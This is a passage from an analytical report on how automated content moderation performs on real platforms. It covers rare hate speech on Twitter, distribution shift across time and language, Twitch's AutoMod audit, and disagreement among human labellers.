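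The gain from similar posts may also come partly from how the benchmark was built. Each near-moderated post was included because it resembles a moderated one, and the safe posts all come from organisations that write in much the same way. A post's nearest neighbours can therefore indicate which set it came from, and so the likely answer. Past decisions would probably help less on a live platform.

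Jev's confidence scores were more informative than its F1. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 72 per cent of the posts, and 94 per cent of those decisions were correct, compared with 87 per cent overall. A platform could let such a model decide the confident cases and send the rest to people. The platform would first have to measure both the share of confident decisions and their accuracy on random posts, where most of the confident decisions would be that a post is harmless.

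### A day of tweets

Hate speech is rarer than the full range of violations on Bluesky, and the earlier evidence on it is bleaker. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from nearly every tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. It sampled 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in total. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacks people for belonging to a group, while an offensive one contains insults, threats or swearing without such an attack. On average, 0.7 per cent of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India.

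The researchers then used the representative tweets to test popular open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective, and two small language models that received instructions but no special training. They compared the results with those on two kinds of conventional test. Functional tests are short examples, each written to check a known difficulty. Academic datasets are real posts that researchers collected to train and test hate speech classifiers. Mean average precision was 87.2 per cent on the functional tests, 40 per cent on the academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on the representative tweets.

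Some of this fall occurs because hate is rare in the representative tweets. A random ranking would score only about 0.7 per cent on them, and far more on a dataset where hate is common. The classifiers' score of 9.4 per cent was about 13 times what a random ranking would get, but still too low for a platform to use them to delete tweets automatically. The size of the fall also varied a great deal. Perspective's score fell from 58.9 per cent on academic datasets to 10.1 per cent on representative tweets in English, but only from 40.1 to 37.7 per cent in French.

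Even the best classifier for a language or country did not have both precision and recall above 50 per cent at any threshold. This was mainly because the classifiers confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. On average, 32.3 per cent of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, including the English one, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking.

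This confusion does more damage on a live platform than in a test, because offensive posts are much more common than hateful ones (2.5 times as common in the French sample and 19 times in the Portuguese). Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.7 per cent of posts are hateful and a classifier catches 67 per cent of them, but also flags 15 per cent of offensive posts and 0.5 per cent of neutral ones. Its precision is 42 per cent if 1 per cent of posts are offensive, but only 24 per cent if 7 per cent are, even though the classifier and the share of hateful posts are the same. A test set with too few offensive posts would miss this drop in precision.

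Tonneau and colleagues found other false positives. Some tweets reported hateful remarks to criticise them. Others differed by a few letters from a common hateful phrase, such as a complaint about emigration that the classifier apparently treated as one about immigration. Many were replies that might have been hateful, but no one could tell without the tweet they answered. The classifiers also missed hateful tweets, partly because academic datasets concentrate on different groups from the ones that people on Twitter attacked most often.

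### Why a language model did worse on Twitter

The classifiers in HateDay were small or old by 2026. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same day first published in April 2026, included a large modern language model. It used labels for 540,000 tweets, of which 360,000 were sampled at random and the rest were chosen to favour tweets with the most likes, replies and shares. Across the eight languages, 0.29 per cent of the random tweets were hateful, and 0.025 per cent were both hateful and violent. The hateful share is lower than HateDay's partly because the new study followed Twitter's own policy, while HateDay also counted attacks on political groups as hate. Those attacks made up as much as 66 per cent of HateDay's German total.

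Tonneau and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 whether each tweet was hateful. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. The older classifiers had the same trade-off. The researchers concluded that any fully automatic system they tested would either remove a great many acceptable tweets or leave much of the hate online.

Language models had very different tasks in this study and the Bluesky study. That may explain why this result seems to contradict the Bluesky results, in which the models did far better than the platform's own system.

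Prevalence alone could account for much of the difference. Violations were about nine times as common among the random Bluesky posts as hate was among the tweets. If Gemini kept its Bluesky error rates but hate were as rare as it was on Twitter, its precision would fall from 55 per cent to 11 per cent. Someone who saw only the 11 per cent might well conclude that the model couldn't do the job, even though its error rates were the same.

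The harms also differed. Six of the nine Bluesky labels cover sexual images, nudity, gore and self-harm, which a model can often recognise from the picture alone. The Twitter study covered only hate speech in text, where a model has to tell an attack on a group from an ordinary insult. In ModerationBench, most disagreements between the human labellers were also about rude, intolerant or threatening posts.

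GPT-5.1 also had much less guidance. Its prompt contained a short general definition of hate speech, a list of typical forms, and an instruction not to count posts that were merely offensive. The Bluesky models received about 3,000 words of policy, including exceptions, and these detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts they flagged. GPT-5.1 answered only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't raise a threshold to make it flag fewer posts.

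Finally, the Bluesky study used newer models. It is unclear how much this helped, since GPT-5.6 Terra, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.1, had the lowest precision of the four general-purpose models on random posts. Neither study tested the other's models or prompts, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed. The Twitter result is good evidence against deleting tweets solely because a language model with a generic prompt flagged them, but much weaker evidence about a newer model with a full policy and an adjustable threshold.

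### Ranking posts for people to review

A classifier with poor precision can still save reviewers a lot of time. In the Twitter study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent that the best conventional classifier scored highest. At a prevalence of 0.29 per cent, a reviewer reading those tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with about one in every 345 when reading at random.

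Twitter had removed few of the hateful tweets. Five months after they were posted, 20.4 per cent were gone, including some that users had probably deleted themselves. Twitter's account suspensions explained 8.6 percentage points of this. After allowing for other features of the tweet and its author, Tonneau and colleagues found that a scam was 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than a neutral tweet, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was at most 2.8 points. Violent hate did not appear more likely to disappear than other hate, but there were too few cases to be sure.

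To see whether Twitter could have done better, the researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people decide on them. The software gives each tweet a hate score between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the logarithm of one plus the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Reviewers work down the list from the top, each reading 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. Three people read each tweet, so each additional reviewer adds about 267 decisions a day. The researchers estimated how much exposure to hate the reviewers could prevent by measuring the share of all early engagement with hateful tweets that went to tweets the reviewers reached.

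With as many moderators as Twitter reported in 2023, spending 31 per cent of their time on hate speech, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of exposure to it. Preventing 80 per cent in English would have cost about $66 million a year at $20 an hour. That is about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's 2021 revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. In German, it would have cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. Covering all eight languages would have cost 7.9 per cent of revenue, which is not clearly below the British maximum after allowing for sampling error.

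Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The simulation only partly supports this. It assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears and always recognise hate, although the study's own annotators agreed with each other only moderately. A maximum fine is also a weak incentive if regulators seldom impose it, and hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages without such a law.

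Other assumptions make the estimate too pessimistic. Three readers per tweet is probably more than platforms use. The ranking also came from conventional classifiers, of which Perspective was the best in all eight languages. A language model that gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer might rank tweets better, but the study did not test one.

The results also depended heavily on language. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hate in German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, because there were more tweets to check and the classifier ranked them less well. With the staff that Twitter reported, the simulated system made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

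## How posts change across time, language and community

A live platform can differ from a test in more than the share of violations. Posts change from month to month and from one community to another, and platforms rewrite their rules. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of data a system was trained or tested on and the distribution it handles in use.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

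| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of posts | The right answer for each post | A football tournament fills the platform with fans' slang |
| Label shift | The share of violations | What violations and harmless posts look like | Spammers post the same advertisements ten times as often |
| Concept shift | The right answer for the same post | The post | A scandal turns an ordinary phrase into an insult |

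If x is a post and y is the right answer, covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y), and concept shift changes P(y | x).

Real cases usually combine several kinds of shift. Tonneau and colleagues took random samples of 30,000 tweets per language from the same day in 2022 and found 32 hateful tweets in Portuguese and 181 in French. With the recall of 67 per cent and false positive rate of 1.5 per cent used earlier, precision would be about 5 per cent in Portuguese and 21 per cent in French. This calculation assumes pure label shift, but the two languages differ in many other ways, so the error rates would probably change too.

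A change of policy is the clearest case of concept shift. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, into four levels of risk. After a policy change, 10,000 of them belonged at a different level. A system that followed the old policy perfectly would have been wrong about a fifth of the 50,000 posts, although the posts themselves had not changed. Policy changes may usually affect a smaller share, since the researchers built this dataset to study them.

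When the mix of posts changes, a platform can notice by comparing this month's posts with last month's, and its old labels are still correct. Concept shift, in which the correct label for the same post changes, is harder to notice because the posts may look the same as before. Some of the old labels also become wrong, so further training on them teaches the model wrong answers.

As the example of ironic posts showed, a classifier's overall error rate can change when the mix of posts changes, even if it judges each kind of post as well as before. Suppose it misjudges 2 per cent of common posts and 30 per cent of unusual ones. On a test set where 10 per cent of posts are unusual, its overall error rate is 1.8 + 3.0 = 4.8 per cent. If half the posts are unusual, the rate is 1 + 15 = 16 per cent.

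The test can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose another classifier is wrong about 4 per cent of common posts and 15 per cent of unusual ones. Its error on the test is slightly worse, at 5.1 per cent, but in the 50/50 setting it is only 9.5 per cent. Reporting the error rates for common and unusual posts separately would reveal this, provided the test has enough unusual posts. A test of 1,000 posts would contain only 100 unusual ones, so the 30 per cent error rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

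### What Twitch's filter missed and blocked

AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, seems to have difficulty with hateful messages that contain no slurs. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used test accounts to send over 107,000 English comments from four research datasets to chat streams that only the researchers could see. They set AutoMod's discrimination filters to the strictest level and recorded what it blocked.

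| Dataset | Kind of comment | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, mostly indirect hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts with indirect hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

About 90 per cent of the hateful comments that AutoMod missed contained no profanity. The researchers took 110 missed comments that had no slurs and replaced the name of the group under attack with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. A careful human moderator would have blocked those versions too, so the result matters mainly because AutoMod had let through the same attacks without the slurs.

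AutoMod also blocked many harmless comments containing sensitive words. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs and had a language model write educational or empowering statements with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these at a moderate setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest one, although Twitch's guidelines allow certain sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. The statements were deliberately difficult, so the table gives a better idea of how often AutoMod blocks other harmless comments.

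The researchers also tested whether AutoMod takes the conversation into account. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether they arrived alone or among 100 harmless ones. This is weak evidence that AutoMod ignores context, because the harmless comments were unrelated to the hateful ones and gave no reason to judge them differently.

The overall recall of 22 per cent averages results from 6 to 41 per cent and depends on how many comments came from each dataset, so it does not estimate how much hate AutoMod misses in real chats. If most hate on Twitch contains slurs, AutoMod catches more of it than the audit suggests. Twitch also appears to remove some messages with slurs before they reach AutoMod.

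Moderation that relies on particular words especially harms communities that use those words differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled "offensive". It also cites a test of four hate speech models, all of which misjudged most harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. A classifier trained only on examples of a slur used as an attack will make this mistake when it is applied to a community that uses the slur affectionately.

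### Machine-written and human-written tests

Language models can write thousands of test posts cheaply, but these may be easier to classify than posts by people. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) compares moderation models on both kinds using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts. The established models averaged 0.92 on GPT-HateCheck, a set of hate speech tests that a language model wrote. The table gives results on four other tests and includes SafePhi, a model the researchers trained.

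| Test | OpenAI's moderator | Llama Guard | SafePhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, short examples by researchers | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Ten human-labelled datasets combined | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hateful tweets from TweetEval | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| OffensiveLang, machine-written | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Machlovi and colleagues conclude that the moderators have probably adapted too closely to the predictable style of machine-written text. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because the moderators also scored low on OffensiveLang, whose posts were written by a language model. Whether a moderator has trained on similar posts may matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote them. SafePhi had trained on 90 per cent of the combined human-written data and scored 0.89 on the rest, but only 0.53 on human-written tweets from elsewhere.

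Some of the fall probably comes from the labels. The ten datasets used different definitions, and the researchers reduced all the labels to "safe" and "unsafe". They counted merely offensive tweets as unsafe, including one in which the author says only that they ate yellow snow as a child. A moderator that calls this tweet safe is scored as wrong. The comparison therefore reflects changes in both the posts and what counts as the right answer, and it cannot show how much each contributed to the fall.

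### New users and new prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied changes in what people ask a chatbot. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English requests by date, by location, and by when users first appeared and how often they wrote. This gave 192 settings in which the training and test requests came from different periods, places or groups.

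Researchers trained three small open models on 27 sets of requests, for a total of 81 trained models. In each setting, they compared a model with another copy of the same base model that had been trained on data matching the test. GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer.

| Difference between training and test | Settings | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won | Similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
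| Time | 64 | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Location | 72 | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same requests scored 0.96. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a 73 per cent "average loss", which is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose every comparison by a small margin and still give useful answers.

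Performance fell fairly little over time on average, though losses tended to grow as the training data got older. In these comparisons, the better-matched model had trained on requests from every month up to the test, including the older months used to train the other model. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on requests from separate groups or places. Frequent users also tended to send the same template repeatedly, so a model trained on their requests may have seen near-copies of the test requests. Either the overlap in training data or the repeated templates could help explain why losses were twice as large across user groups as over time, even though requests differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods.

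A platform can therefore use a measure of how much its posts have changed as a warning, but the measure is a poor substitute for checking moderation decisions. The experiment tested small models answering chat requests, so its percentages are weak evidence about moderation. It still gives some reason to prefer training data from the community that a system will serve.

### Which languages have reviewers and data

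The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to disclose how many moderators they have for each EU language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares these disclosures with estimates of how much people post in each language. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives the main figures, from reports between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. 16 million EU users on X (14 per cent), 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat had no moderator for their national language. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages.

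A platform can have moderators for a language and still have too few. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian. For the same amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55 per cent as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5 per cent as many on X, according to *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*.

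These comparisons are approximate. The researchers estimated the volume of posts on X from a single day in 2022 and assumed that a platform had no moderators for any EU language missing from its report. In countries whose official language had no moderator on X, an average of 31 per cent of tweets were in that language, so many posts there were in other languages, which may have had moderators. Software also checks posts in languages without moderators, but the platform may have no staff who can tell whether its decisions are right.

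Translation only partly overcomes language barriers in moderation. In the survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers. Developers also often translate training data because many languages have so little of it, but *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) warns that this amplifies linguistic errors.

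Some languages have millions of speakers but little training data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied four such languages: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on these languages, notes that moderation errors are typically high where resources are limited.

Moderation that relies on users instead of staff can also be difficult in small languages. On X, users can add explanatory Community Notes to posts, but a note appears only after people with different political views have rated it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language may have too few raters for notes to appear, even if those raters hold a good range of views.

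### Whether newer multilingual models reduce the difference

Nicholas and Bhatia recount in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* that Meta, Google and others have turned to multilingual models that they say can moderate dozens of languages. Such a model can apply what it learned in one language to another, which could help languages with few examples of their own. But a model that covers a language may still perform poorly in it. GPT-5.1 and the older classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did particularly badly outside European languages. HateDay's results for the older classifiers had already suggested this pattern.

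Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test posts, which included hateful statements without slurs and harmless posts that resembled hate, such as those that quoted hateful statements to criticise them. The researchers measured how often a system gave a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5. The last column shows how well individual native speakers separated the same posts with yes-or-no decisions.

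| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models. In Arabic and Hindi it barely changed, so the better models performed less evenly across languages. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard's training included both Arabic and Hindi.

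The large Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed 77 per cent of the hateful ones, compared with 9 per cent in English. Looking only at wrongly flagged posts would have hidden this problem. An older and simpler classifier missed only 19 per cent of the hateful Hindi posts, though it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It still ranked the posts better than the three newer models did, with a score of 0.64, so the posts were not impossible for software to read.

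Comparing the best and worst of many languages exaggerates differences, because some language will come last by chance. If a system had a true error rate of 10 per cent in each of ten languages, a test with 100 posts per language would still show, on average, a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst. The large Qwen3Guard's rates of missed hate differed by 68.6 points between English and Hindi, far more than the roughly 23.5 points that chance alone would have produced.

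The test has other limits. The Hindi posts were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is, so the result may not hold for Hindi in its usual script. The newer models were designed to judge requests to chatbots, and even the larger ones are much smaller than the leading general-purpose models. Sabadin and colleagues run or advise a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in showing that existing systems rely too much on wording. The results are strong evidence that models can improve on average and still do poorly in some languages, but they do not show how the best current models would perform.

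### When users respond to the filter

Many changes in what people post would happen whatever software the platform used. Others happen because the filter works, since people whose posts it blocks may change what they write next, as spammers do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that users post 1,000 violations a day. The filter catches 95 per cent of the 800 that are of a familiar kind and 10 per cent of the other 200. Its recall is 78 per cent, and 220 violations stay up. Over the next few months, the authors of half the familiar violations change their behaviour:

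| What these users do | Familiar violations | Other violations | Recall | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as before | 800 | 200 | 78% | 220 |
| Stop breaking the rules | 400 | 200 | 67% | 200 |
| Break them in less familiar ways | 400 | 600 | 44% | 560 |

Recall falls in the last two cases, although the filter is just as good at judging each kind of post. In one, the filter has deterred people and fewer violations remain on the platform, while in the other more than twice as many remain. A fall in recall therefore doesn't show that a filter has failed, and the platform also needs to estimate how many violations people still see.

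The number of posts the filter removes would be even more misleading. It falls from 780 to 400 if people stop breaking the rules and to 440 if they find other ways to break them. Someone who saw only this number could easily mistake one outcome for the other.

Some evidence suggests that users can adapt to moderation and want to. Shukla and colleagues found that small changes that kept a comment's meaning could sharply reduce AutoMod's recall, though it still caught most altered versions of some very common slurs. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* describes a survey of 147 frequent social media users from India and Sri Lanka and 17 interviews, and lists ways around moderation among its main findings about Tamil speakers. Neither source measures how quickly people adapt after a platform introduces a new filter.

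People who follow the rules may adapt too. If a filter keeps blocking discussions of discrimination, people may avoid the words that trigger it or stop having those discussions on the platform. Future training data would then contain fewer harmless uses of these words, and a classifier trained on that data might treat them as even stronger signs of abuse.

A test before release cannot measure how users adapt to a filter, because the test posts were written before anyone had encountered it. Sabadin and colleagues recommend replacing test posts on a regular schedule. A platform could also introduce a filter gradually and have people check random posts before and after, although users may take longer to adapt than the trial lasts.

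### New rules without new training

LLM moderators could handle many of the changes in posts across time, language and community, because staff can give them new rules or examples without retraining them. Several experiments support this.

Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models, without training them for the task. On comments from the audit, the models' recall was 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.24 for AutoMod, and their F1 was 0.69 to 0.79, compared with 0.34. Even a model small enough to run on a laptop did far better than AutoMod. This is good evidence that written rules can help software recognise hate without slurs. But the datasets had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the comments in training. Hate was also much more common in the datasets than in ordinary chat.

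*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tests the value of the rules more directly by changing them while keeping the moderation model fixed. An AI agent searched the web and drafted a policy for each subject. Adding these policies to the prompt improved the model's decisions, and in several subjects they worked about as well as expert-written policy sections.

Lu and colleagues used past decisions instead of written rules. Their system turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the most telling phrases, then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. If no case is close enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, staff change the labels in the library but not the models. The system did better than prompting and retraining under both the old and the new policy, with precision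 of up to 86.8 per cent and recall of up to 90.1 per cent for individual risk levels.

This adaptation still takes work. If the policy change affected the same share of labels in the library as in the full set of posts, staff would have to correct about 8,000 labels. The researchers had also used 100,000 annotated posts to train the model that writes the summaries. They tested one policy change in one subject on one platform.

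Changing an LLM moderator's instructions also has less predictable effects than changing a rule in ordinary software. Lu and colleagues note that an LLM moderator may judge the same post differently on repeated runs. It is also sensitive to wording, so an edit can change its decisions on posts the new rule was not meant to affect. Liu and colleagues still trained their LLM moderators at Meta with reinforcement learning, because real policies contain exceptions and fine distinctions that depend on context.

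Concept shift changes the right answer, so giving the model new instructions is a natural remedy. It is less clear whether new instructions help when a model understands a language poorly. Sabadin and colleagues did not test whether more detailed rules would improve the weak results in Arabic and Hindi. None of these experiments followed an LLM moderator on a live platform for months while users responded to it.

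Staff also have to notice a change before they can write a rule for it. To do so, they need regular random samples of posts, judged by people who know the language and the community. In 2023 and 2024, X reported no such people for some official EU languages.

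## Labels on which people disagree

People who know the language and the community can still label the same post differently. Most benchmarks reduce their answers to a single label, so the score doesn't show how much the labellers disagreed.

### From several judgements to one label

The usual method is a majority vote. If three of five labellers call a post toxic, the dataset records it as toxic.

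Suppose that a test set has 100 posts, each of which 60 per cent of people would call toxic. A model that always answers "toxic" scores 100 per cent against the majority labels but agrees with only 60 per cent of the individual judgements. It also scores 100 per cent on another 100 posts, each of which 98 per cent of people would call toxic. The majority labels are the same in both sets, so nobody could use them to tell which decisions users are likely to dispute.

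A majority vote also discards the record of who disagreed. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ labellers found comments more toxic than a control group did. If a post insults a group that one labeller in ten belongs to, and only those labellers object, the majority label is "not toxic", even if more labellers are hired in the same proportions.

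Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic such as kappa or alpha, which allows for agreement by chance. For two labellers,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two people agree on labels, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when violations are rare. Two people who each flag 3 per cent of posts at random will agree on about 94 per cent of them, but their kappa will be 0.

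People often agree only modestly about what is toxic. For *ToxiREX* (2026), three fluent speakers of each of six languages judged Reddit comments in the context of their conversations. Kappa for whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42, and ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The researchers used a language model to pick out conversations likely to contain toxic comments, so agreement on ordinary posts could differ.

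### Mistakes, unclear instructions and values

Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as when a labeller misses a joke or presses the wrong button. Others arise because the instructions don't settle a case, such as whether an insult to a politician counts as harassment. People who understand both the post and the instructions may also disagree about what others should have to tolerate. More careful labelling helps with mistakes and clearer instructions help with unsettled cases, but differences in values remain until someone decides whose view will count.

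A three-to-two vote does not show why labellers disagreed. The *ToxiREX* labellers therefore reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments, corrected their errors and sorted the remaining disagreements into categories, including differences of perspective and cases in which both answers were right. They presumably did this for so few comments because the work is slow.

Some disagreements clearly come from people's experiences. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that personal experience of harassment affects what people call toxic. It would be odd to treat a harassed person's judgement as a labelling error just because most people have not been harassed.

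### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone building a dataset should choose between two approaches. They can ask labellers for their own views, which is useful for predicting how users will react, or have them apply a written rule even if they disagree with it, which a platform needs for software that enforces its policy. Many datasets do neither consistently, which makes it hard to say what a high score on them means.

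They tested the difference by giving 200 tweets to 60 people, in three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Average agreement between labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The people given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Agreement therefore rose because of the detailed guidelines, not because people were told to apply criteria. GPT-5.1 was given only a short definition in the Twitter study, so people given the same prompt might also have disagreed a lot.

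Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report a similar effect with political texts. In one task, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the three researchers, who labelled the texts themselves, from about 0.27 to 0.64. Other labellers might gain less, because the researchers had written the new rules and had already labelled the same texts once. Most of the recent language models they tested also came closer to the human answers, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

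### Separating noise from stable opinion

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) made the first careful measurement of how much majority labels inflate scores. They wanted to know what share of people would agree with a classifier's decisions, without counting labellers' mistakes against the classifier, so they tried to estimate each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same post many times.

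Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw, has 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated judgements, in which someone labelled the same comment again. If a person departs from their primary label with probability p, and the two answers are independent, the answers differ with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues calculated this separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. Where 55 to 60 per cent of labels were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so p is about 0.18. If s is the share of labels that are "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is then

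(s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For s = 0.60, this is about 0.65. Slips made opinion look more evenly divided than it was, but about a third of people still held the minority view.

The researchers then scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It gets a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. The table shows its scores against every individual label and against the estimated primary labels. For toxicity, the measure is ROC AUC, the ranking score that Sabadin and colleagues used. Random guessing gets 0.5 on this measure.

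| Task | Measure | Every label | Primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against primary labels, close to the imaginary classifier's score. Its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while its precision hardly changed. Recall fell because about half of all primary "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority did not find toxic. For the same reason, even the imaginary classifier, which flags every comment that a majority finds toxic, had a recall of only 0.49.

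The figure of 0.73 is uncertain. Estimating people's labelling slips a second way, from patterns across labellers, gave 0.81 on the same comments. The researchers also checked their method on 2,662 cases in which one person had judged the same comment at least three times. The correction moved measured accuracy only 27 per cent of the way towards the accuracy calculated from each person's most frequent answer.

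Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy, but not of ROC AUC or of recall, which anyone can raise by flagging more comments. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object could have a higher ROC AUC than one that only answers yes or no.

A more serious limitation is that asking people the same question again can expose slips but not unclear instructions. Someone who reads a vague question one way today will probably read it the same way next week, so the method counts the answer as a stable opinion. Gordon and colleagues thought that much of the disagreement was irreducible, and cited a study in which a definition of hate speech had done little to improve agreement. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that detailed guidelines might have done much more. The fall from 0.97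 to 0.73 is good evidence that majority labels exaggerate how many people will agree with a classifier, but it does not show how well software could apply a detailed policy.

In The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’*, study co-author Tatsunori Hashimoto asks of software that imitates a human judge of toxicity, "But who is this human?"

### When moderators overrule each other

Volunteer moderators on Reddit overrule each other even though they apply their own community's rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined five years of records from 24 communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove 3.7 million posts and comments. It counted a case as disputed if different moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions.

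The reported figure of one disputed case in seven comes from the share of decisions that concerned disputed cases, which was 13.5 per cent. A dispute takes at least two decisions, so at most about 8 per cent of the items were disputed. Even this share may not be typical of Reddit, because most of the communities studied were political or controversial. On the other hand, many of the "undisputed" items were probably reviewed by only one moderator, and a second might have disagreed.

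Many of the disputes were corrections of crude software. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for transgender topics. The paper's figures for bot involvement are hard to reconcile, because 46 per cent of the decisions in disputed cases came from cases with a bot, yet a bot acted first and a person last in 87 per cent of disputes.

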